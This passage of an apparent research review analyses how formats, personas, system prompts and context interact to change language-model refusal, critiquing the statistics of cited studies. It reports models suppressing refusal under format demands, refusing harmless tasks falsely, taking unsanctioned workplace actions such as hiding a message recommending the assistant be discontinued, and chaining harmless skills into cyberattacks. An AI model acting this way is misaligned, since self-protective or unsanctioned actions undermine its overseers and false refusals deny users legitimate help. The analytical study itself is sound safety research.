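where $\theta$ is the angle between them. At 60 degrees, half the push is lost, and at 90 degrees all of it is.

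The success of the other vectors shows that steering could still restore refusal in that context. It also suggests a second explanation, that the instructions move the activations into a region where the model refuses less, and moving them back is enough. The layer at which researchers steer may matter too. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) suppressed refusal in two models by steering them toward a compliant persona. Adding the refusal direction at an early layer did not restore refusal, but adding it at late layers partly did.

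A shifting refusal direction makes one of the multiple-choice results harder to interpret. Epifantsev and colleagues measured how closely Llama's activations aligned with its refusal direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Questions the model usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 of harmless text. This could mean that the multiple-choice format keeps the model from representing refusal. But they derived the direction from a different set of prompts, so if the format rotates the direction, a low score could also mean that the model still represents refusal, but along a different direction.

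Some evidence also suggests that format and refusal are linked inside the model. *Steering Externalities* (2026) steered three models toward replying in JSON without adding any text. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 85% to 75% in Llama 2 7B, from 85% to 70% in Gemma 7B and from 25% to 23% in Llama 3 8B. The last change is small enough to be noise.

### Has the model's judgment changed?

A model that refuses less often may have stopped recognizing that the request is harmful, or it may still recognize the harm but have switched to a task or output format in which it doesn't refuse. These explanations call for different remedies, because if the only problem is that the format leaves no way to refuse, adding one could restore refusals.

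A model's judgment of whether a request is harmful can differ from its decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations at the end of the user's request cluster by whether the request is harmful, even when the model accepts it, while activations at the end of the whole prompt cluster by whether the model will refuse. When they asked models whether harmless requests could cause harm, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes. The answer usually stayed no when they steered along the refusal direction, although doing so makes models refuse harmless requests.

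This makes the rival account possible but does not show that it applies to neutral instructions. In Qwen3 1.7B, the directions for harm and for instructions carried partly overlapping information, so adding instructions might also affect the model's judgment of harm.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest support for the rival account in *When Choices Become Risks*. They turned 300 harmful questions into multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful. Averaged over 14 models, one of them tested in two modes, the share of English replies with concrete harmful detail rose from 5% for open questions to 52% for the most effective format. Because the options were themselves harmful, a harmless addition did not cause this rise. But they also tested a harmless addition, an extra option to refuse.

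| Model | Harmful compliance without a refusal option | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

The first five models mostly chose refusal once it was one of the options, so they could evidently still detect a problem with the question. The extra option might also have prompted refusals itself. A safety-oriented system prompt, which left the options unchanged, lowered GPT-4o's rate as far as adding the refusal option did.

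When refusal had its own letter among the answer options, Llama 3.1 8B chose it only 2% of the time. Epifantsev and colleagues have causal evidence that choosing a letter suppresses refusal in this model. The 2% rate suggests that the lack of a refusal option does not fully explain the problem.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the harmful options with harmless ones. The rate of seriously harmful replies, which had ranged from 27% to 71% across four models, fell to 2% or less. They take this as evidence that the multiple-choice task alone doesn't cause the failure. However, this control can't show whether a model noticed that the question was harmful, because any model that picks a harmless option counts as safe.

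Llama 3.1 8B can adopt a new format and still refuse, provided the format allows for refusal. When Dai and Patel's sample exchanges began with a neutral label, the model copied the label in 87% of its refusals. Gemma 4 31B almost never copied it when refusing.

The rival account works best for the instruction to answer with a single letter. It doesn't explain the effect of the harmless examples well, because models given those examples could still refuse in ordinary words, yet the share of safe replies rose in some cases and fell in others.

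An experiment to separate the two accounts would cross three factors:

- The request is either harmful or a closely matched harmless one.
- The prompt contains no added instruction, a format demand that leaves no room for refusal, or a neutral instruction of the same length that does leave room.
- The prompt either does or doesn't give the model an explicit way to decline.

Judges would score refusals by meaning rather than by the first word. The matched harmless requests would show whether giving the model an explicit way to decline makes it decline everything.

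The experiment would also need to measure whether the model judges the request harmful. The simplest way is to ask the model whether the request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did, but the question itself changes the task. Measuring the model's activations along the harmfulness direction at the end of the request avoids that problem. The added instruction would then have to come before the request, because these models process text from left to right and later text can't alter earlier activations. The researchers would also have to derive the direction again with the instructions present, in case it shifts as the refusal direction seems to.

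| What the addition changed | Judgment of harm | Refusal when the model has a way to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task or format | Unchanged | Returns to its earlier rate |
| The judgment of harm | Separates harmful from harmless requests less well | Stays low |
| How readily the model refuses | Unchanged | Stays low |

The third outcome would fit neither account, because the model would still detect the harm and be able to refuse, but would have a higher threshold for refusing.

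## Experiments that cross personas, system prompts and circumstances

A factorial design varies several factors independently and tests them in combination, so it can show whether a persona's effect depends on the rest of the prompt, which changing one factor at a time can't do. For the pharmacy assistant, an operator would write eight system prompts, one for each way of including or omitting the dose rule, the Max persona and the format rule, and send the same customer questions to all eight.

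This design uses responses efficiently. With 100 responses per prompt, the persona's effect is measured by comparing 400 responses with it to 400 without it, and the same 800 responses can be regrouped to measure the effects of the other two instructions. Changing one instruction at a time needs four prompts, so 800 responses would leave only 200 on each side of a comparison. The eight rates are also enough to calculate the two-way and three-way interactions.

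However, researchers still have to calculate the interactions between factors. A regression with one term per factor estimates average effects and treats them as additive on its scale. Most of the large crossed experiments relied on such regressions, although some of their published rates show interactions that the regressions left out.

### Personas and false refusals

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mentioning a person's identity makes models refuse harmless tasks. The study crossed 15 personas, such as "a Muslim person" and "an able-bodied person", with three tasks, nine wordings and 16 open-weight models. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, whether a text is polite and whether a text is offensive. Unlike the Max prompts, these prompts ask how such a person would classify the text and never tell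 the model to be that person.

The researchers tested each text with ten of the 135 possible combinations of persona and wording, chosen at random, which gave 127,010 prompts per model. False refusals averaged 1.4% on the logic task, 5.6% on politeness and 14.7% on offensiveness.

To rank the factors, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues measured how much knowing each one changes the distribution of refusals. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. In their logistic regression, switching from the logic task to the offensiveness task multiplies the odds of refusal by 64, and mentioning a Black person instead of an atheist multiplies them by 14. They conclude that earlier research probably overestimated the effects of personas.

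The regression has no interaction terms, such as persona-by-task or persona-by-model. It therefore assumes that mentioning a Black person multiplies the odds of refusal by 14 in every model and on every task. It also assumes that each task has the same effect on those odds across all personas and models, which the published refusal rates contradict.

| Model | Politeness | Offensiveness | Odds of refusal multiplied by |
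|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.6% | 23.5% | 19 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.7% | 87.4% | 12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.7% | 13.2% | 1.8 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 11.9% | 17.3% | 1.6 |
| Value assumed by the regression | | | 8.2 |

Each rate comes from about 50,000 prompts, so these differences can't be due to chance. Task and model interact strongly on the log-odds scale, even though the regression fits the data fairly well overall.

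The effect of a persona on refusal also depends on the model. The Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 models refused 48% of the time on average when the prompt mentioned a Black person and 41% when it mentioned a White person. Qwen1.5 32B refused most often for a non-binary person (16%), a transgender man (15%) and a transgender woman (15%). Because the models rank the personas differently by refusal rate, persona and model interact on every scale, such as percentage points or log-odds.

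Persona and wording also appear to interact. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5 32B never refused without a persona and refused 17% of the time with one. With a persona, the refusal rate was 52% across the three wordings that let the model answer freely. The averages imply a rate near zero for the other six wordings, which told the model to reply only with a label.

| Qwen1.5 32B, offensiveness task | Label only | Free answer |
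|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0% | 0% |
| Persona | under 1% | 52% |

Neither the persona nor the freedom to explain caused refusals by itself, but together they appear to have caused them half the time. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern and refused 40% of the time when both were present. This would fit the evidence from Epifantsev and colleagues that demanding a single-letter answer suppresses refusal.

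However, the way the researchers counted refusals could produce the same pattern. Their program counted any reply that began with "No," as a refusal. A model asked whether a Muslim person would classify a text as offensive might well begin that way and then answer the question. Without a persona, the model is only asked to classify the text, and a model required to give a label can't begin with "No,". The researchers did not have people check the results, so it's unclear how much of the 52% is refusal.

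The ranking is also an average over 16 models, six of which almost never refused. Personas may have little effect on average but still account for nearly all the refusals in the model an operator chose, as they did in Gemma 2 9B on the offensiveness task.

### Personas that the model has to imitate

In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) used system prompts that told four Chinese models to speak exactly like a given person, which makes these personas more like Max. They combined every persona with 240 social groups and six requests, such as "Say something toxic about [group]", and collected more than 1.4 million replies.

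They wanted to learn how these factors jointly affect refusal, but they fitted a separate regression for each factor, so none of the regressions could include an interaction. They did this partly to avoid problems caused by correlated factors. But the factors aren't correlated in a design that includes every combination equally often, so one regression could have included all three factors and their interactions.

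Their results still show that the effect of a persona depends on the model. Simple personas such as "a good person" and "a bad person" made Qwen-Turbo and Ernie 4.5 less likely to refuse than with no persona, but made DeepSeek-V3 more likely to refuse. Liu and colleagues counted a prompt as refused only when all three replies to it were refusals. This rule lowers the measured rates (a model that refuses half the time would score 12.5% if its replies were independent), but it can't make a rise in the underlying refusal rate look like a fall.

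### Discriminability and willingness to refuse

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth used signal detection theory to find out whether system prompts change response bias or discriminability.

The theory treats a model as if it gave every request a score for apparent harm and refused when the score passed a threshold. The scores of harmless and harmful requests form two overlapping bell curves. Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between their centers. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $FA$ is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, then

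$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)].$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so $z(50\%) = 0$, $z(84\%) = 1$ and $z(2.3\%) = -2$. A lower $c$ means the model refuses more requests of every kind.

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote system prompts from eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering, refusing, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named the priority ("Be safety-first when responding"), an explicit one added conditions, and the third kind also gave instructions for unclear cases. They wrote three wordings for each level in each family and tested the resulting 72 prompts on 13 models.

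The prompt family affected the criterion, $c$, more than discriminability, $d'$. Its partial η², the share of variation a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors' contributions, was 0.286 for $c$ and 0.080 for $d'$. The average $c$ was 0.553 with prompts that put answering first and 0.302 with prompts that put refusing first, and it was lower with the refusing-first prompts in all 13 models. Clearer prompts also lowered $c$, from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, without significantly changing $d'$.

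Partial η² uses squared differences, so it exaggerates the contrast between the effects on $c$ and $d'$. The drop of 0.251 in $c$ moves both $z(H)$ and $z(FA)$ up by 0.251. The largest gap in $d'$ that the researchers report, 0.21 between answering first and evidence first, could come from $z(H)$ and $z(FA)$ each moving about 0.105 in opposite directions. In these units, the effect on willingness to refuse is therefore a little over twice the effect on discriminability.

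Both effects are modest in percentage points. At the average $d'$ of about 2.37, moving from answering first to refusing first would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 81%, and false refusals from 4.1% to 6.9%.

The results for $d'$ also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted all other replies as non-refusals, including questions about the user's intent and offers of safer help. A prompt that makes a model respond to harmful requests with questions would therefore lower its $d'$, even if the model recognized the harm just as well. This may be why prompts that put clarification first had one of the lowest values (2.28). Another language model labeled the replies and agreed with a human rater on 69% of a sample of 105.

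### A threshold shift that looks like an interaction

Effects might also add on a scale from signal detection theory. Suppose an operator can add two cautious sentences to the pharmacy assistant's prompt. Each alone lowers $c$ by 0.5, and together they lower it by 1.0. The assistant starts at $c = 1$ and its $d'$ stays at 2, so $H = \Phi(1 - c)$ and $FA = \Phi(-1 - c)$, where $\Phi$ converts a $z$ value back into a rate.

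| Prompt | $c$ | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence | 1.0 | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| Either sentence | 0.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| Both sentences | 0.0 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| Prediction from adding percentage points | | 88.3% | 11.1% |
| Prediction from adding log-odds | | 83.4% | 18.0% |

The two sentences shift the threshold equally, but the first raises refusals of harmful requests by 19 points and the second by 15. For harmless requests, the first adds 4 points and the second adds 9. In this example, these differences come entirely from the shape of the bell curve, but someone who compared percentages would conclude that the sentences partly duplicate each other on harmful requests and reinforce each other on harmless ones.

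Adding effects in log-odds gives a more accurate prediction for harmful requests, with an error of less than one percentage point. For harmless requests it predicts 18.0% when the true rate is 15.9%, so a study using log-odds would also report a small interaction. A researcher who suspects that instructions only move a threshold should therefore also check whether effects add in $c$, which requires testing both harmful and harmless requests.

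It is unknown whether real instructions add in $c$, because Gupta and Tanwisuth never combined two prompt families. Each of their system prompts had one priority, whereas the pharmacy assistant's has three. They acknowledge this limitation.

The three most capable models also contributed little evidence. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 of the requests used to calculate $d'$ and $c$, compared with 850 for the other ten models. Only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models received were harmful, so changing one reply to a harmful request can move the refusal rate by as much as 12.5 points. Leaving out the three models barely changes the main result, with a partial η² of 0.360 for $c$ and 0.063 for $d'$, but the result then covers only the ten open-weight models.

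### Does clarity work the same way in every prompt?

Gupta and Tanwisuth's regressions for $d'$ and $c$ add one effect each for prompt family, clarity and model, and treat any interactions between these factors as noise. They could have tested for interactions, because their 312 combinations of model, family and clarity were enough data to include every two-way interaction and still estimate the noise.

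They did test one interaction on a different outcome, the type of reply. They sorted 2.4 million replies into six types, such as answering, refusing and asking for clarification, and found that the effect of clarity depended on the prompt family. The chi-squared statistic was 15,025 for the interaction and 7,018 for the overall effect of clarity. The replies reuse the same requests, so the p-value means little, but the comparison suggests that the variation in clarity's effect between families was at least as large as its average effect.

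This is unsurprising given the wording of the prompts. The clearest prompts that put answering first tell the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, which the vague versions don't do. The clearest prompts that put refusing first warn against refusing too much. Clarity, as Gupta and Tanwisuth use the term, therefore includes different instructions in different families. $c$ may fall partly because more of the clearer prompts mention refusing.

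### Twelve circumstances at once

The UK AI Security Institute's study has the most factors. Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 simulated workplace tasks in which a model can do something that people would not want, which the researchers call an unsanctioned action. In one task, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

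They varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, meaning that they could give a goal-directed model a reason to act against people's wishes:

- whether the system prompt gives the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people want
- whether people plan to replace or restrict the model
- whether anyone will review its actions
- whether the action would achieve its aim
- whether people can read its reasoning

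The other six were instructions to avoid misaligned actions, instructions to act independently or consult people, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of a formatting tag.

These settings allow about 7.4 million combinations in a task that includes all of them. Järviniemi and colleagues chose the settings at random and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, or roughly 2,500 for each model on each task. With so few samples per combination, they needed a regression to connect them:

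$$P(\text{unsanctioned action}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-b - c_1(F_1) - \dots - c_{12}(F_{12})\big)}.$$

Here $b$ sets the starting rate for a given model and task, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the effect of the setting chosen for factor $i$. These effects have nothing to do with the criterion $c$ in signal detection theory. Taking log-odds of both sides gives

$$L(P) = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}).$$

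The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between that goal and what people want, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. In 92% of the cases where a goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned actions. Whether the action would achieve anything made little difference.

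### What an average effect can hide

The equation assumes that effects add in log-odds. Each $c_i$ depends on the setting of only one factor, so telling a model to consult people multiplies the odds of an unsanctioned action by the same amount whether or not the model has a goal. The regression would still estimate an average effect for each factor even if this assumption were badly wrong.

When factors interact, an average effect depends on which combinations the researchers sampled. Suppose telling a model to consult people halves the rate of unsanctioned actions from 20% to 10% when the system prompt includes a goal, but leaves it at 20% when it doesn't. Järviniemi and colleagues included a goal in 89% of samples. With that mix, the average rate would fall from 20% to 11.1%, close to the 10% expected if the instruction halved the rate in every prompt. If only half the prompts had included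 a goal, the average would have fallen to 15%.

In the researchers' own results, the effects varied widely across tasks and models. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on the Claude 4.5 models in one task, where a user asks the assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Without a goal conflict, these models almost always sent it. When the researchers removed this task and three others in which the right action was debatable, the effects of goals and goal conflicts became much smaller for the more capable half of the models.

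Increasing the amount of irrelevant material led to more unsanctioned actions in Anthropic's models, fewer in Meta's and almost no change in Google's. Because the effect changes direction, circumstance and model interact on every scale. A regression that pools several companies' models and gives them all the same $c_i$ can produce a small average effect when the individual effects are large and opposite.

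### What the appendices reveal about interactions

Järviniemi and colleagues ran one exploratory test for interactions between the factors. They tested whether the prospect of success affects a model's behavior more when the model has a goal, when nobody reviews its actions, or when it has particular instructions about reasoning. They found nothing significant and gave three reasons for not looking further: estimates of interactions are less certain, many interactions would average out across models and tasks, and interactions are probably smaller than main effects.

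These are reasonable grounds for setting priorities, but they aren't evidence that the effects are additive. The test covered three of the 66 possible pairs of the twelve factors. An interaction that averages out across 23 models can still matter to an operator who uses one of them.

The sampling was also poorly suited to testing combinations of safety instructions. Only 5% of samples contained the most detailed instruction to avoid misaligned actions, and 5% contained the strongest instruction to defer to people. About 0.25% contained both, or roughly six samples for each model and task. Pooling all the models and tasks gives around 1,500 samples with both instructions, which may be enough to estimate their average interaction but not their interaction in a single model. The researchers have released their transcripts, so others could estimate the average.

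The appendix on how well the regression fits is more informative. For a few models and tasks, the researchers ran the same combinations of settings 30 times each to estimate how accurately a perfect rule could predict the model's actions from the settings, given that the actions are partly random. On average, an additive regression that also included task-specific settings explained roughly half of the variation that a perfect rule could explain.

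Interactions could account for some of the half that the regression doesn't explain. A more complicated effect of a single factor could not, because each $c_i$ already allows a separate value for every setting. But details of the tasks that the regression leaves out could also contribute. In one task, a random choice of which transcripts the model had to review seems to have made a large difference. The estimates are also rough, and one came out above 100%. Even so, the regression leaves enough unexplained that interactions could be large.

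### Testing additivity directly

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) first hypothesized additivity. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct choose repeatedly between performing a harmful act and losing a goal. The model answered with one of two letters, and the difference between its scores for those letters is the log-odds of choosing harm.

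Jaipersaud and Creager had already asked the model to compare goals with each other and harms with each other, which gave each goal an importance value and each harm a severity value. If importance and severity add, these values should predict choices between goals and harms that were not used to fit the regression. They found that the additive rule explained more than half of the variation in such choices. This is better evidence for additivity than a regression fitted to the same choices it describes, because the values came from separate questions. Still, it covers one model and two factors, and the unexplained variation could come from interactions or from imperfect measurements of the values.

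The clearest explicit test of an interaction concerns political framing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from China and two from elsewhere, using prompts in Chinese and English. The models saw politically sensitive images or, in some trials, text naming the subject instead. The study measured how often their replies promoted the Chinese government's official account.

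| Models | English prompts | Chinese prompts | Change in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From China | 7.1% | 18.7% | +11.6 | 3.0 |
| From elsewhere | 1.6% | 6.4% | +4.8 | 4.2 |

Chinese prompts had more than twice as large an effect on the models from China as on the other models when measured in percentage points, but a somewhat smaller effect when measured in odds. Yang and colleagues added a language-by-origin term to a logistic regression and found no significant interaction (p = 0.187). They conclude that prompt language has about the same effect whatever the model's origin.

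A p-value of 0.187 means the data are compatible with no interaction, but also with a fairly large one. The odds ratio for Chinese prompts in the models from China is about 0.72 times the ratio in the others. If the regression's estimate is similar, this p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.44 to 1.18. The true odds ratio for the models from China could therefore be less than half the ratio for the others, or slightly larger than it. To support additivity, the researchers would need to state in advance which interactions are too small to matter, and then show that the whole interval lies within that range.

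Even this interval is probably too narrow. The regression accounts for many trials sharing an image, but not for the small number of models. With only two models from outside China, it can't separate an effect of origin from the peculiarities of those two models.

The result also applies only to framing. Refusal rates from the same trials look less additive. Switching from English to Chinese lowered refusals from 5.2% to 4.1% in the models from China, cutting the odds of refusal by about a fifth, and from 3.6% to 1.0% in the other two models, cutting the odds by almost three quarters. The second drop is larger in both percentage points and odds, so prompt language and model origin may interact in their effect on refusal even if they don't in their effect on framing.

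## Harmless parts that form a harmful whole

In the earlier experiments on refusal, the request stayed the same and the model's reaction to it changed. For example, neutral instructions can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request. In some other tasks, each part is harmless and the harm comes only from combining the parts, so a model can judge every part correctly and still help someone do harm.

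Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy assistant for the label dose of a painkiller, then of a cold remedy, and it answers both correctly. If the two products contain the same active ingredient, a customer who takes both could exceed that ingredient's daily limit. The dose rule doesn't prevent this, because the assistant never suggests more than the dose on either label.

An ideal assistant would answer either question alone without a warning, but would add one when the same customer asks both. Its warning rate would be 0% for each question alone and 100% for the two together, an interaction of 100 percentage points. Because the harm is non-additive, a model whose warnings showed no interaction would be handling these questions wrongly.

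### Requests that a model has to infer

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse harmful requests that are implied but never stated. They took 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and wrote four versions of each. One version stated the request outright, and the others spread the relevant information over two, three or four pieces of text. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question. They tested 15 models with no other text, and with 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of old books around the pieces.

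The table shows the average share of replies that did not fully carry out the harmful request.

| | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request stated outright | 99.9% | 95.9% | 94.5% |
| Request inferred from pieces | 55.6% | 43.2% | 41.9% |

A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe. A reply with prohibited content that didn't fully carry out the request could score 4 and count as safe. The table therefore doesn't show refusal rates, and the models probably refused less often than it suggests.

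The two rows also differ in more than whether the prompt states the aim. A prompt that stated the request contained nothing else, while the pieces included much of the answer. A model that received the pieces mostly had to organize information already in the prompt, and it might refuse less often for that reason. Adding an explicit statement of the aim to the same pieces would separate this effect from the effect of leaving the aim unstated.

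Fu and colleagues conclude that longer contexts widen the gap in safe-reply rates between stated and inferred requests, from 44 to 53 percentage points. In log-odds, however, the gap shrinks. Adding 64,000 tokens of text divides the odds of a safe reply by almost 60 when the prompt states the request, but only by 1.7 when the model has to infer it. The figure of 60 is imprecise because the safe-reply rate for stated requests starts at 99.9%, so close to the maximum, but the odds clearly fall by a larger factor for stated requests.

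The effect of context length also depends on the model. With inferred requests, GPT-oss-120b's share of safe replies fell from 91% with no added text to 40% with 64,000 tokens, while Qwen3-Next's rose from 44% to 60%. Because the shares moved in opposite directions, model and context length interact whichever scale is used to measure safety.

Failing to notice the harm seems to explain the unsafe replies, at least for GPT-oss-20b. At its lowest reasoning setting, with 16,000 tokens of context, the model carried out the request without recognizing the harm in 73% of its replies, and in another 20% it gave a warning but still complied. At the highest setting, these shares fell to 13% and 10%. This classification relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced the reply. Difficulty in connecting the pieces doesn't explain the unsafe replies, because a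 model that can't work out the aim can't carry it out. When the researchers split up harmless tasks in the same way, the three models they tested worked out the aim at least 95% of the time.

GPT-oss-120b gave safe replies 86% of the time when the pieces were adjacent and 68% when they were scattered. For GPT-oss-20b, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points.

### What a safety reminder gained and cost

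Fu and colleagues also added a system prompt that told models to consider whether the combined information could cause harm. They measured false refusals on 100 harmless but sensitive queries at each context length.

| Model | Safe replies to inferred requests | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% to 97% | 4.7% to 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% to 76% | 3.3% to 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% to 99% | 2.3% to 13.3% |

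The reminder seems to have made the models better at telling harmful queries from harmless ones, not just readier to refuse. If the safe replies were all refusals, discriminability ($d'$) would have risen by about 0.9 for GPT-oss-20b and 0.7 for GPT-5.2. It also rose for GPT-4.1, which became safer without refusing more harmless queries. These increases are much larger than the differences in $d'$ that Gupta and Tanwisuth found between their families of system prompts, perhaps because this reminder named exactly what the models were missing.

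However, Fu and colleagues don't say that the harmless queries were split into pieces. A model that has learned to treat scattered information as a sign of harm might refuse many more harmless tasks that involve it, such as summarizing a technical manual.

Safety training increased false refusals more in a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The more effective of two training methods raised the rate of safe replies to inferred requests from 34% to 82%, but it also raised the rate of false refusals from 2% to 41%.

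### Pairs of skills

An agent is a model that can use tools, and a skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of public skills that cause harm together. From a collection of 4,000 skills, they chose 70 pairs with complementary functions for each of eight kinds of cyberattack. An agent then ran each pair in an isolated test environment, and the researchers counted a harmful outcome only if it actually happened.

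When the user's prompt described only a harmless task, 17.0% of the unmodified skill pairs led to the harmful outcome, compared with 3.1% of random pairs. Prompts that helped the agent connect the two skills led to harm in 27.9% of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini.

The random pairs show that the choice of skills matters, but not that the harm requires both. If one of the chosen skills caused the outcome 17% of the time by itself, the results for the pairs would look the same without any interaction. Zhou and colleagues' definition of an attack requires the skills to be harmless in isolation, but their main results give no rates for skills run alone. Pairing each chosen skill with an unrelated one would be a stronger test than replacing both.

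Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, searched for risky pairs of skills using a list of ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Of 1,520 public skills, 651 contained no forbidden combination on their own. These 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and in 22% of the pairs the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

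The researchers then explicitly asked six models to download and run an outside program, changing only the skills in the system prompt. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with a risky pair. The risky pair therefore did not make the models more willing to comply. But the request was suspicious whatever skills were present, so the experiment tests how skills change a model's reaction to a fixed request. Zhou and colleagues tested whether two skills can turn a harmless request into a harmful action, which this experiment does not address.

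### Harmless questions with the wrong image

An image can also make an ordinary question dangerous. In one test case, a user who feels very cold asks for the warmest place to put their hands, and the image shows a fire.

Lee, Shu and Xiong (*Compositional Unalignment*, 2026) trained two models to recognize such cases. They gave another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, 122,218 photographs of everyday scenes and asked it to write a question for each that would be harmful only with that image. It declined to write one for 93% of the photographs. Most of the questions it wrote failed later checks, usually because the question sounded harmful by itself or the combination wasn't harmful, leaving 710 images. Each image appeared in training twice, once with the harmful question and a refusal that offered a safer alternative, and once with a harmless question and a helpful answer.

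| Model | Safe replies to harmful combinations | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 26% to 70% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 13% to 74% | 0.2% to 6.3% |

The test combinations came from a separate benchmark, so the models had not seen them in training. Lee and colleagues reproduced a more elaborate training method with less computing power than its developers used. It made Qwen2.5-VL safe in about 60% of cases but raised its false refusal rate to more than 40%.

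The matched pairs should teach a model to refuse the combination rather than the image. Lee and colleagues didn't train a version without the harmless questions, so it's unclear how much the matching contributed to the low rate of false refusals. The pairs also varied only the question. No harmful question appeared in training with a harmless image, so a model could learn to refuse certain questions without looking at the image.

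Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues use a two-by-two design, which can detect this shortcut. They pair the original image or a harmless substitute with the original question or a harmless substitute. For each combination, they take the log-probability of starting a refusal minus that of starting to comply, then calculate the two-way interaction from the four values. A model that reacted only to the question would have an interaction of zero.

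### Who checked that the parts were harmless

Each study had a different standard for calling a part harmless.

| Study | What "harmless alone" meant | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | No piece states the whole request | A model checked all 300 sets of pieces |
| Zhou and colleagues | Each skill passes a security check | Three automated scanners each passed about 98% of the skills |
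| Wang, Qian and colleagues | No skill has a forbidden combination of capabilities | A program matched patterns in the skill's text and code |
| Lee and colleagues | The question sounds ordinary and the image shows an everyday scene | A model checked the question without the image, but the researchers assumed the image was harmless |

Fu and colleagues use the weakest standard. The model that checked their pieces found at least one sign of danger in 54% of the sets, even though no piece gave away the whole request. In those sets, a model that judged each piece correctly would already have some reason to suspect harm. Separate results for the sets with and without such signs would show how often models miss harm that no single piece reveals.

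In the image study, Qwen3-VL-32B wrote the questions, checked them and judged the trained models' replies. If it fails to recognize some kinds of harm, that could affect both the training examples and the scores.

Only Wang, Qian and colleagues report a human review, which covered the flagged pairs but not the single skills. The reviewer examined 200 cases, each a pair of skills with one forbidden combination. About 18% were real risks after weighting by how common each combination was, so most of the rule's warnings were false alarms. The reviewer could see two models' verdicts and agreed with them in all 159 cases where the models agreed with each other. The models may have been accurate, or their verdicts may have influenced the reviewer.

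### How many parts harm can need

These studies suggest that two harmless parts can be enough to form a harmful whole. They can't show whether some harms need more than two parts, because Zhou and colleagues tested only pairs, and Lee and colleagues always combined one image with one question.

Fu and colleagues tested sets of up to four pieces. With no added text, the average share of safe replies was 60% with two pieces, 54% with three and 52% with four. They acknowledge that the kind of reasoning changed along with the number of pieces. They also didn't test smaller groups from within each set, so two pieces of a three-piece set might have been enough to produce the harmful answer.

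Wang, Qian and colleagues forbid ten combinations of capabilities. Seven are pairs, and the other three are triples that each include a forbidden pair. Any group of skills that breaks these rules must therefore contain a single skill or a pair of skills that already breaks them, so testing groups of three could never reveal a new kind of harm.

Suppose three parts each add 40 units to a total, and harm occurs only when the total exceeds 100. Tests of single parts or pairs would miss the harm because it occurs only when all three are combined.

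| Parts present | Total | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| Any one | 40 | No |
| Any two | 80 | No |
| All three | 120 | Yes |

Someone who tested each part alone and every pair would find no harm. If harm is scored as 1 and no harm as 0, every two-way interaction is zero when the third part is absent, and the three-way interaction is 1. Measured in units, however, the parts' contributions add up, so there is no interaction on that scale. The threshold determines how many parts are needed to cause harm. If each part added 15 units, seven parts would be needed.

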